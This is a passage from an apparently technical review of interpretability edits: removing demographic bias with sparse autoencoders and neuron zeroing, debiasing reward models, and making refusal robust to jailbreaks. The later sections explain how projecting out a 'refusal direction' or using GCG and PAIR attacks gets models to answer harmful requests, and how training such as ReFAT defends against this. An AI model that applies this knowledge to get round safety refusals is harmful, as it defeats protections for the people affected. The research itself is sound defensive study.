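P(c) is the fraction of the time the model gives the profession label c, and R(c) is that fraction under the reference distribution. For gender, R is one half for each label. If the model labels nurses female 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53. An even split scores 0, and always giving the same label scores 1 for gender and 2 for race. For education, the reference distribution comes from US labour statistics, since jobs do differ in the qualifications they need.

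An even split between "Male" and "Female" is a debatable target, because the instruction to choose one for "nurse" doesn't specify whether the answer should follow labour statistics. Wang and colleagues avoid this kind of test for that reason, and one of their benchmarks scores models on how well they identify which groups are overrepresented in which occupations. An edit that pushed every profession to an even split might remove that knowledge along with the stereotype.

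### Attribution and correlation

Shan and Mueller edited the model by setting sparse autoencoder latents to zero, and compared ways of choosing which ones to zero. Attribution ranks latents by their effect on the probability of the model's answer, as estimated with integrated gradients. Correlation ranks them by how closely their values track the group label, whether or not they affect the answer.

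Suppose latent A is active on almost every name that the model labels Asian, but later layers don't use it. Latent B is active on names of all kinds and strongly raises the probability of the answer "Asian". Choosing latents by correlation would select A, while choosing them by attribution would select B.

In each case Shan and Mueller zeroed the top 100 latents per layer at the last token of each name or profession. The table shows the results for the larger model. Bias is the average KL divergence over professions, measured on the same attribute as the latents (race, gender or education).

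| Task used to choose the latents | Method | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 94.9 → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 94.9 → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.9 → 94.3% | 0.910 → 0.700 | −23.1% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 94.9 → 81.1% | 0.910 → 1.011 | +11.1% |
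| Gender of names | Attribution | 87.3 → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.3 → 87.5% | 0.686 → 0.656 | −4.4% |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3 → 87.3% | 0.686 → 0.662 | −3.5% |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.3 → 87.6% | 0.686 → 0.690 | +0.6% |
| Education of professions | Attribution | – | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Education of professions | Correlation | – | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7% |

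In the best result for race, bias fell by a third and accuracy on names fell by 2 points. The small drop in accuracy is slightly odd, because attribution had picked these latents for their effect on the race labels of names. The model may have other ways to infer race from a name, or the latents may have affected its confidence without changing its answer.

The change in bias varied widely between professions, which the averages don't show. Race bias fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.31 for sewers. The gender result is weaker than it looks because almost every profession kept the same score, and drops of 0.54 to 0.59 for cooks, CEOs and supervisors account for nearly the whole average change.

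The latents with the highest attribution respond to dates and numbers, technical terms and programming syntax, and are not obviously about race or gender. Shan and Mueller think the model uses formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. A simpler possibility is that some of these latents help the model format lists neatly. Attribution-based edits increased perplexity, a measure of how irregular the output text is, by 30 percent on average, and by 70.5 percent for the latents chosen from the gender of professions. The best race edit increased it by only 3.4 percent, so bad formatting is unlikely to explain that result. A comparison with randomly chosen latents would have helped, but Shan and Mueller compared only sets chosen by attribution, correlation or a combination of the two.

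The effects of the edits also depended on word order. When the request for the label came before the name or profession, every race edit increased race bias and reduced accuracy on names. Gender edits still reduced bias but lowered accuracy somewhat. This is the most serious problem for the claim that recognition and stereotyping are separate, since changing the word order shouldn't matter if the edit removes a stereotype from the model. The result fits Nguyen and Tan's finding that a race subspace can fail when the prompt becomes a list.

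In the smaller model, attribution reduced gender bias by about 24 percent but race bias by only 2.5 to 3.9 percent, so race was no longer the easier concept to edit.

### Prior collapse

Education is the one case where attribution did much worse than correlation. After the attribution edit, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many jobs, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". Before the edit, it labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75 percent of the time and "Master" 25 percent; afterwards, it always chose "Bachelor". For counsellors, "Master" fell from 75 percent to zero and "Bachelor" rose from 25 to 86 percent. According to Shan and Mueller, the edit removed the latents the model used to tell jobs apart, leaving it with the most common answer in its training data.

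The correlation edit spread the answers out instead, which brought them closer to the labour statistics on average, but not every answer improved. The unedited model always gave lawyers a doctoral degree, while the edited one gave 29 percent of them only a bachelor's, which is not usually enough to practise law in the United States.

Edits aimed at one concept also changed bias in another. Zeroing the attribution latents for education lowered gender bias to 0.619, further than zeroing any set of latents chosen for gender did. Zeroing the attribution latents for the gender of professions raised education bias from 1.692 to 2.266. So at least some of the latents behind gender stereotypes also help the model predict what qualifications a job needs, and editing them to change one will affect the other.

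### Pronouns and stereotypes

Shan and Mueller also tested the edits on WinoGender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out who a pronoun refers to. In the invented example "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the mechanic. The set includes 240 "gotcha" sentences, where the pronoun doesn't match the gender of most people in the occupation.

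Zeroing the attribution latents for the gender of professions raised accuracy on the gotcha sentences from 69.6 to 79.6 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5 to 81.4 percent, so accuracy on the remaining 480 sentences stayed at about 82 or 83 percent. These results are better evidence than those from the list task, because the sentences have right answers and random damage to the model would not raise accuracy on them.

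However, the method of choosing latents made little difference here. Editing the latents chosen by correlation gave a score of 78.6 percent on the gotcha sentences, and editing those on both lists gave 78.3 percent, although both edits had slightly increased gender bias on the list task. WinoGender also can't show whether the model still recognises gender where it matters. The mechanic is the one who finished the repair whether the pronoun is "she" or "he", so a model that ignored gender completely could get every sentence right.

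### Switching off neurons

Switching off individual neurons needs less computation than using the autoencoder. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tried this using StereoSet, a benchmark of sentences with stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated versions. D'Souza ranked GPT-2 neurons by the ratio of their activation on the stereotyped version to their activation on the other two. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, yet zeroing the top-ranked neurons one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotype by only 0.01 to 0.03 percent on average. Between 41 and 51 percent of the changes made the stereotype more likely. The ratio was probably a poor guide, because dividing by an activation close to zero gives a very large ratio even if the neuron does very little.

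D'Souza's second method trained a probe to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones, then found about 400 neurons that the probe needed. Without them, the probe did no better than chance. But zeroing such neurons inside the models barely changed how often they preferred the stereotyped sentence, from 58.2 to 57.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and from 56.0 to 55.9 percent for GPT-2, where 50 percent would be neutral. D'Souza concludes that many other neurons carry the same information. In GPT-2, a probe could already identify the stereotyped sentence with 73 percent accuracy from the word representations that enter the first layer.

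*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in three larger models. Probes read stereotype-related information best around the middle of the network, but its estimated influence on the answer peaked at the final layer. The late peak is partly to be expected, because the final layer feeds directly into the output. Zeroing single latents reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others, and no latent had a consistent effect across all the social categories tested.

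*Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) instead chooses neurons by comparing their activations on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. The method then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

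In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing 20 neurons reduced religious bias from 6.0 to 1.5 percent on questions without enough information to answer. On questions with enough information, bias went from 3.8 to −1.7 percent, so the model leaned against the stereotype. The effects were less predictable in the smaller 1B model, where zeroing five neurons reduced bias on the questions without enough information from 5.3 to 3.7 percent, but zeroing 40 increased it to 6.7 percent. When five other neurons, chosen for race, were zeroed, the model had a police officer demand to search a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him. The same edit added neighbours who "started to hate" a Latino family to a story that had contained no hostility.

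Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in the score. A neuron that suppresses a stereotype can score as high as one that strengthens it, and the method removes both. A more basic problem is that any neuron that helps the model tell Muslims from Christians will score highly, even if it has nothing to do with stereotypes. Martra and colleagues did not test whether the edited models could still recognise the groups.

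One study argues that demographic processing and general ability use separate circuits, because the edited 1B models kept 99.5 percent of their benchmark performance on average. But the edit removed only 40 neurons, or 0.031 percent of those in a 1B model's MLP layers, and removing any 40 neurons would probably do little damage. The study also did not compare these neurons with randomly chosen ones, so its results show that they can affect biased answers, but not that they affect them more than other neurons would.

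Zhang and colleagues added a label for equal or different treatment to each question and found the 100 neurons per layer that responded most to the correct label. Zeroing these neurons reduced correct answers by 17 percent on questions that call for different treatment and by 35 percent on questions that call for equal treatment, much more than zeroing random neurons did. This is causal evidence that the neurons affect the answers, but perhaps only because the model needs them to read the label, which was still in the prompt during the test.

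### How separable are they?

Recognition and stereotyping are at least partly separable in Gemma-2 9B, since an edit cut race bias by a third and left the model able to identify the race of almost every name. But the edit is not ready for use because it makes bias worse when the label comes first, and none of the methods in the neuron studies is more reliable.

Naming the race associated with "DeShawn" is also a very easy test of recognition. The reasons for keeping demographic information come from law, medicine and the detection of discrimination, none of which Shan and Mueller tested. Asking their edited models Wang and colleagues' factual and legal questions would be a much better test. In medicine, Ahsan and Wallace zeroed race latents, but this barely changed the model's biased decisions.

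The two sides may not need to agree on one edit for every use. An inference-time edit can be on for résumé screening and off for legal questions, so an employer can have its model ignore race and gender without imposing that on anyone else. This doesn't help with a general-purpose assistant, which may get both kinds of request in one conversation. Someone would still have to decide when race and gender are relevant, because none of these methods can.

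## Can a classifier be stopped from relying on a misleading cue?

Deciding what information is relevant is easier when a classifier has one narrow job. A program that sorts biographies by profession should use what people have done at work and ignore their gender. But if every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, as in the earlier example, the program can learn to use gender instead.

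Marks and colleagues built this worst case from Bias in Bios, the dataset of short online biographies. Their biased training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while their balanced test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They ran the biographies through Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. On the balanced set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male) 87.4 percent of the time. It must therefore have correctly classified about 99 percent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

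The erasure methods described earlier can't fix this using the biased data alone. They need gender labels, which here are identical to the profession labels. LEACE, for example, would make the average activations of nurses and professors equal, so a linear classifier could no longer learn the professions either.

### Letting a person judge relevance

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to work without the missing labels. It first ranks sparse autoencoder latents by indirect effect, which here means how much zeroing a latent would change the log-probability that the classifier gives to the training label. They estimated this with integrated gradients for latents throughout the model, from the word embeddings to the later layers, and kept the 67 with the largest effects.

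A person then reads the passages on which each latent is strongest, looks at which words become more or less likely without it, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with those latents still at zero and the language model unchanged.

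Zeroing the latents raised accuracy on the balanced set from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and retraining then raised it to 93.1 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handles worst, rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent, and then to 89.0 percent with retraining. This is still below the 91.9 percent from training on balanced data.

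After the edit and retraining, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender only 52.0 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so the classifier could easily have learned to use it again if the remaining latents, or the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, had contained a clear trace of it.

The human judgements were also good. Marks and colleagues tried using the balanced data instead to pick the 55 latents that most affected how well the classifier predicted gender. Zeroing those gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5 percent, but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9 percent. Marks and colleagues had to abandon a version of SHIFT that used single neurons, because almost none of the neurons had a meaning people could recognise.

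### Deleting the words instead

Critics argued in 2025 that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to show that SHIFT is useful. Of the 55 latents, 10 come from the embedding layer, where a token's activation depends only on the token itself, so a latent there can respond to "she" or "her" but can't combine several clues about the person. The critics zeroed only these 10 latents and got most of SHIFT's improvement. Zeroing the other 45, from deeper in the model, helped the worst group much less.

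An ordinary linear classifier trained on the biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it needed no autoencoder.

| Classifier | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data, no edit | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| All 55 latents set to zero | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents set to zero | 85.6% | 72.3% |
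| Only the 45 deeper latents set to zero | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 latents set to zero, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted before training | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because the critics read the activations from an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues did. At the original layer, deleting the words gave an overall accuracy of only 86.5 percent. But the task can be done almost without a language model. In one run, the critics deleted the gendered words and trained a classifier on another model's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and the classifier still reached 92.7 percent accuracy.

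SHIFT did stop the classifier from relying on gender, but the test can't show whether it removed the concept of gender or only the effect of pronouns, because either edit would pass. The difference matters for cues that can't be removed by deleting a short list of words, such as a confident tone.

One defender of SHIFT accepted that word deletion matches it on this task, but still thought the experiment was informative, because SHIFT could have left enough gender information for the classifier to use and so failed even here. The defender also acknowledged that, more worryingly, SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would probably fail wherever word deletion fails. The improvement from the deeper latents is some evidence that SHIFT does more than delete words, but the defender called such evidence very weak.

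In principle, SHIFT has one clear advantage over deleting gendered words. A person reading through a list of influential latents might discover a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas somebody must already suspect gender to think of deleting gendered words. The experiment didn't really test this, because Marks and colleagues had built the gender cue into the data and knew what to look for. A better test would hide a cue in the training data and give the latents to someone who doesn't know what it is. Even then, if the cue were a set of words, the simplest repair might be to delete them.

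### Scoring autoencoders by the cues they remove

Some later papers improved SHIFT but kept the same test. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose autoencoder with one specialised for rare concepts. This raised worst-group accuracy without retraining from 76.0 to 88.5 percent, but after retraining the two autoencoders gave almost the same accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which needs fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT, and tested it on models as large as Gemma-2 9B. Neither paper's results on Bias in Bios can resolve the objection about word deletion.

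Other researchers turned SHIFT into a way of measuring how good an autoencoder is. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) defines the score as

S = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

A_biased is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_edited is its accuracy after the edit, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. Marks and colleagues' results without retraining would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The method can replace the human judge by training a second probe to predict the misleading cue and zeroing the latents that most affect that probe. This makes the test quick, but someone has to name and label the cue in advance, so the score doesn't measure SHIFT's ability to discover one.

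*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this score, called spurious correlation removal, among its eight tests for autoencoders. Besides Bias in Bios, the test uses Amazon reviews, labelled by product category and by whether the review is positive. The reviews are probably a harder case, since people can praise or criticise a product in many different words.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. On Gemma-2 2B, the best scores came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in nested dictionaries. For most other designs, a larger dictionary made the score worse. They suggest that large dictionaries split a concept into many narrow latents, so that no small group of latents contains the whole concept. An autoencoder might have separate latents for "she" in medical text and "she" in sports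 reports, and a researcher who zeroed only one would leave the other in place.

These rankings may not mean much, however. Chanin (2026), who co-authored SAEBench, audited its tests and advised researchers to stop using this one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses artificial activations created from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to build a perfect autoencoder and score it. With 10 latents zeroed, it ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents zeroed, better autoencoders tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the score and one measure of true quality. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2 2B, the 10-latent score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if they were getting worse.

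One possible reason is that the test zeroes a fixed number of latents. If a perfect autoencoder stores the misleading cue in a single latent, zeroing 10 also deletes nine others, and some of those may be useful for the task. An autoencoder that spreads the cue over 10 latents would lose less. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that the score gets less reliable as the test zeroes more latents.

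The audit weakens what had been the most systematic evidence on the subject. It doesn't show that SHIFT fails on harder cues, because it concerns the quality of autoencoders.

### Reward models that prefer style to substance

A reward model is a language model that scores answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. If it gives higher scores for length, confident wording or agreement with the user, regardless of quality, the model in training will learn to produce more of these. The critics of the Bias in Bios test suggested that it would be more useful to try SHIFT on reward models, and several groups have since tried similar edits on them.

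In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the method closest to SHIFT to target reward models' preference for Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for latents that were consistently stronger on the Markdown version. They then set the top 10 latents to zero in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

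In the benchmark, the reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the better formatting in easy pairs, both answers have the same formatting in normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the better formatting in hard pairs. On average, the edit raised accuracy by 7.3 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 5.1 points on easy pairs and 1.0 point on normal pairs. Some loss on easy pairs is a good sign, because the model could previously use formatting to pick the correct answer there. But a model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on easy and hard pairs, and the gap between them only shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the bias seems to remain.

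The objection to Bias in Bios applies here too. The Markdown latents were mostly in the first few layers, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. A short program could strip these symbols from every answer before the reward model scores it. The main experiments compare SteerRM with the unedited model and with another internal edit, but not with stripping the symbols.

That other edit subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every activation. It reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6 and 59.5 percent, where guessing would give 50, and Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary. The comparison doesn't support such a strong claim, because subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the difference between Markdown and plain answers unchanged at that layer. Projection or affine concept editing would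 have been a fairer alternative, since either would have removed the difference.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used projection without an autoencoder, and it worked on several cues. For hedging, they took the difference between the mean activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and answers that state the same thing directly, then projected this direction out of the activation that the model uses to compute its score. Before the edit, all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer the direct version when they had ranked the answers correctly without any hedging, and the hedged version when they had not.

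A simple penalty for long answers may not be enough to correct length bias in reward models. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured long answers to maths problems, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Projection reduced both biases because it removes the effect of length on the score, whether that effect is positive or negative. It did not work well for sycophancy, a bias towards answers that agree with the user, or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suspect that these biases are too entangled with real signs of quality for one direction to capture.

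A reward model usually computes its score as r = w·h + b, where h is the final activation and w is a list of weights. Projecting a direction out of h therefore has the same effect as removing that direction from w. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit the weights directly:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

C is the direction in which activations change as an attribute such as length increases, and λ sets the strength of the edit. For example, if w = (2, 1), C = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new weights are (0, 1), and changes along C no longer affect the score. To find C, Liu and colleagues train an autoencoder with certain latents constrained to track named attributes, then calculate how activations vary with each of these latents. On a new dataset, BiasReducer selects which attributes to correct without information about which answers are better.

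Across five reward models, the best version raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on hard pairs from the benchmark that SteerRM used, from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on real user preferences that conflict with style, and from 67.0 to 73.9 percent on a third benchmark. It beat two methods that retrain the reward model. A simpler version that corrected one attribute gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks, but only about half a point on each when Liu and colleagues replaced C with the latent's own direction in the dictionary. A latent can therefore be good at detecting a concept while its direction is a poor guide to removing it. This may partly explain why zeroing race latents did so little in the medical experiments.

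However, pairs in which the better answer has the worse style can overstate an edit's success, because an edit that made the model dislike good style would also do well on them. Liu and colleagues guard against this by limiting how much accuracy an edit may lose on ordinary preference data. They also used the edited reward model to train other models, which is a more convincing test. Training with the original reward model increased the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited one increased it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers slightly higher with the edited reward model (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29 with the original). Llama 3.2 3B's sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the original reward model and fell to 0.03 with the edited one, while quality stayed the same.

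The drop in sycophancy is surprising given that Fein and colleagues found this bias hard to remove. The two results are not directly comparable, because BiasReducer can correct several attributes at once and the sycophancy scores were already low. BiasReducer may have reduced sycophancy partly by reducing a trait that often accompanies it, such as excessive confidence.

Other researchers design the reward model from the start to avoid relying on misleading cues. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trains an encoder to separate the misleading attributes from the rest of the text's representation, then trains the reward model only on what remains. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score hardly changes with the length of a maths answer. These methods require new training,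 so they can't repair a reward model already in use.

SteerRM, BiasReducer and the projection method all correct for cues that researchers had already named, so they don't test whether reading latents can uncover an unexpected one. Unexpected cues can also be found without looking inside the model. Arcuschin and colleagues ran an automated search that rewrote résumés and found that one model favoured Spanish speakers in hiring decisions. To improve on this approach, SHIFT would need to find cues that the search misses, or find cues with fewer resources.

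## Can knowing how refusal works make a model harder to jailbreak?

The edits so far tried to stop a model from using a concept, such as gender in a hiring decision. For refusal, researchers instead want to make it harder to disrupt a chat model's use of the concept of harmfulness, so that the model responds to a harmful request as harmful even when someone has disguised it.

They measure progress by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack.

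### One direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer, and subtracted the harmless averages from the harmful ones. They kept the one difference that best controlled refusal and used it as the refusal direction, r. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but answered many of them when the researchers projected r out of every activation. When they added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

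The yoga answer suggests that r may represent how harmful a request seems rather than the decision to refuse it. A model that treats yoga as dangerous will also refuse, so these experiments can't show which of the two r represents. The direction also strongly affects refusal but doesn't fully control it. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of requests in another test set, but to only 22.6 percent when the prompt began with the model's standard safety instructions.

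Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one such direction. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for directions that produce refusal when added and prevent it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones:

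r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

The b vectors are at right angles to one another, and every mixture of them should control refusal. All the tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the mixtures had weak effects as the number of dimensions rose.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. Removing one refusal direction often weakened another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the other as strongly present in the activations at every layer. Several directions came close to passing, and removing them together had more effect than removing any one. Because the researchers had optimised all the directions on the same target answers, the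 directions may not correspond to fully separate mechanisms.

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, beyond the model's ability, or too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with the safety-related ones closest together. Yet steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders suggest this is because the categories share a core of refusal latents and add others that affect the style. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) also finds that steering along such directions in Gemma-2 9B can change the wording of a refusal while the model still refuses.

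### Why refusal is so concentrated

One explanation is the training data. Refusals in safety datasets tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that training on the first word of an answer pushes the final activation towards that word's own vector. If every refusal starts the same way, training pushes the final activations for all harmful requests in nearly the same direction.

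Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix M with one row per example, it is

stable rank = (total squared size of M) / (squared size of M along its strongest direction)

The stable rank is 1 if every row lies along one line, and it grows as the rows spread over more directions. For the table of opening tokens that the model has to learn, it is exactly 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. If 80 percent of refusals start the same way, the stable rank is 1.25, and if ten openings are equally common, it is 10.

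The formula covers only the training targets, but in experiments on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the activations also followed it to some extent. More varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks inside the model, and removing a single direction then did less to stop the model refusing. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, fine-tuning models to express refusals differently so that refusal is less isolated from everything else. Both defences use interpretability to diagnose the weakness and training to fix it, without editing activations.

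### What jailbreaks do to the direction

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreak prompts work by weakening the refusal direction. They ran four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, including GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find text to add to a request, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. For each successful jailbreak, they compared the model's activations for the original and altered requests. In all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed against the refusal direction far more than would be expected by chance.

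For each successful jailbreak prompt, they then used affine concept editing to reset the activation's position along the refusal direction to the average for the original, undisguised requests. This disabled nearly all the jailbreaks without reducing the quality of the text.

This result is a little weaker than it looks because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even questions about yoga. Restoring it might therefore stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. In the reverse test, removing the direction from undisguised harmful requests got harmful answers from Llama 3 8B 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for GCG and 29.9 percent for PAIR. Weakening the direction is thus often enough to cause a jailbreak, and real jailbreaks do weaken it, but some may also rely on other changes.

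### Training without the direction

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and trains it to behave well anyway, but running real attacks during training takes a lot of computing time. Yu and colleagues' method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), imitates these attacks by removing the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests while training the model to refuse them. Without its usual signal of harm, the model has to learn to use other evidence.

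The loss has a part for harmful requests and a part for harmless ones:

L = L_harmful + L_harmless

L_harmful = −p · average of log P(refusal | H − R) − (1 − p) · average of log P(refusal | H)

L_harmless = −average of log P(helpful answer | H)

H is the activations at all layers, and H − R is the same activations with the refusal direction removed. The constant p is the probability that a training example has the direction removed. Training penalises the model for failing to refuse harmful requests, whether or not the refusal direction has been removed, and for failing to help with harmless ones.

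Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 normally and 0.05 without the direction. The penalties are then 0.11 and 3.00. With p at one half, the part of the loss from harmful requests is about 1.55, and nearly all of it comes from the case without the direction. Training will therefore mostly strengthen whatever other evidence the model can use.

The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Otherwise, training might remove a direction that the model no longer used. Unlike the hiring experiments, which edited activations at inference time, ReFAT edits them only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary one with new weights.

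Latent adversarial training (LAT) also disturbs activations during training, but it doesn't locate a concept first. As *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes the targeted version, each step searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite that change:

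minimise over the weights: loss(good answer | H + δ), where δ is the worst change of limited size

Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal direction is close to this worst change, which would make the search unnecessary. For each harmful request, they ranked the direction against 99 random ones of equal length by how much each made the model prefer compliance. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will have little to do with refusal, so beating 99 of them is not very hard, and the trained models are a better test.

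### The results on Llama 3 8B

Yu and colleagues tested three other kinds of training. Ordinary refusal training uses the same examples without removing a direction. R2D2 runs GCG throughout training, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) disturbs the model's input vectors instead of its later activations. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first four result columns are attack success rates, where lower is better. The fifth is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests from the XSTest benchmark that the model answers, where higher is better. The last is the number of forward and backward passes through the network per training step.

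| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Harmless requests answered | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | – |
| Refusal training | 4.91% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 1 and 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.77% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% | 2,566 and 6 |
| CAT | 7.39% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 11 and 11 |
| LAT | 3.25% | 9.06% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 11 and 11 |
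| ReFAT | 7.60% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 1.5 and 1 |

After ReFAT, removing the refusal direction raised the success rate only from 7.6 to 10.4 percent, so the model must have learned to recognise most harmful requests in some other way. This is unsurprising because ReFAT trains the model with that direction removed. The results for PAIR and GCG are better evidence of how it handles real attacks. ReFAT did best against PAIR, while LAT and CAT did better against GCG. The comparison with LAT isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that others had trained instead of training one on their own data.

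ReFAT's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. LAT needs about nine times as many passes per step, and R2D2 about a thousand times as many. ReFAT also did not make the model refuse more harmless requests, at least on the 100 held-out examples in this test. It helped the other two models too, though they remained easier to attack. In Mistral 7B, for example, PAIR's success rate fell from 69.7 to 21.8 percent.

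Some jailbreaks still worked. Yu and colleagues noticed that the GCG prompts that defeated the trained Llama model often led it to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in very colloquial English. They had computed the refusal direction from instructions in a narrower range of language, and they suggest using a more varied set. A race direction computed from one prompt format can fail in the same way when it is applied to another.

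These results come from models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and an attack can disrupt that reasoning too.

### A fixed direction works too

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, changed this recipe. Their method, DeepRefusal, calculates the refusal direction once, before training, and then removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

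h′ = h − Q · M · (h·u)u

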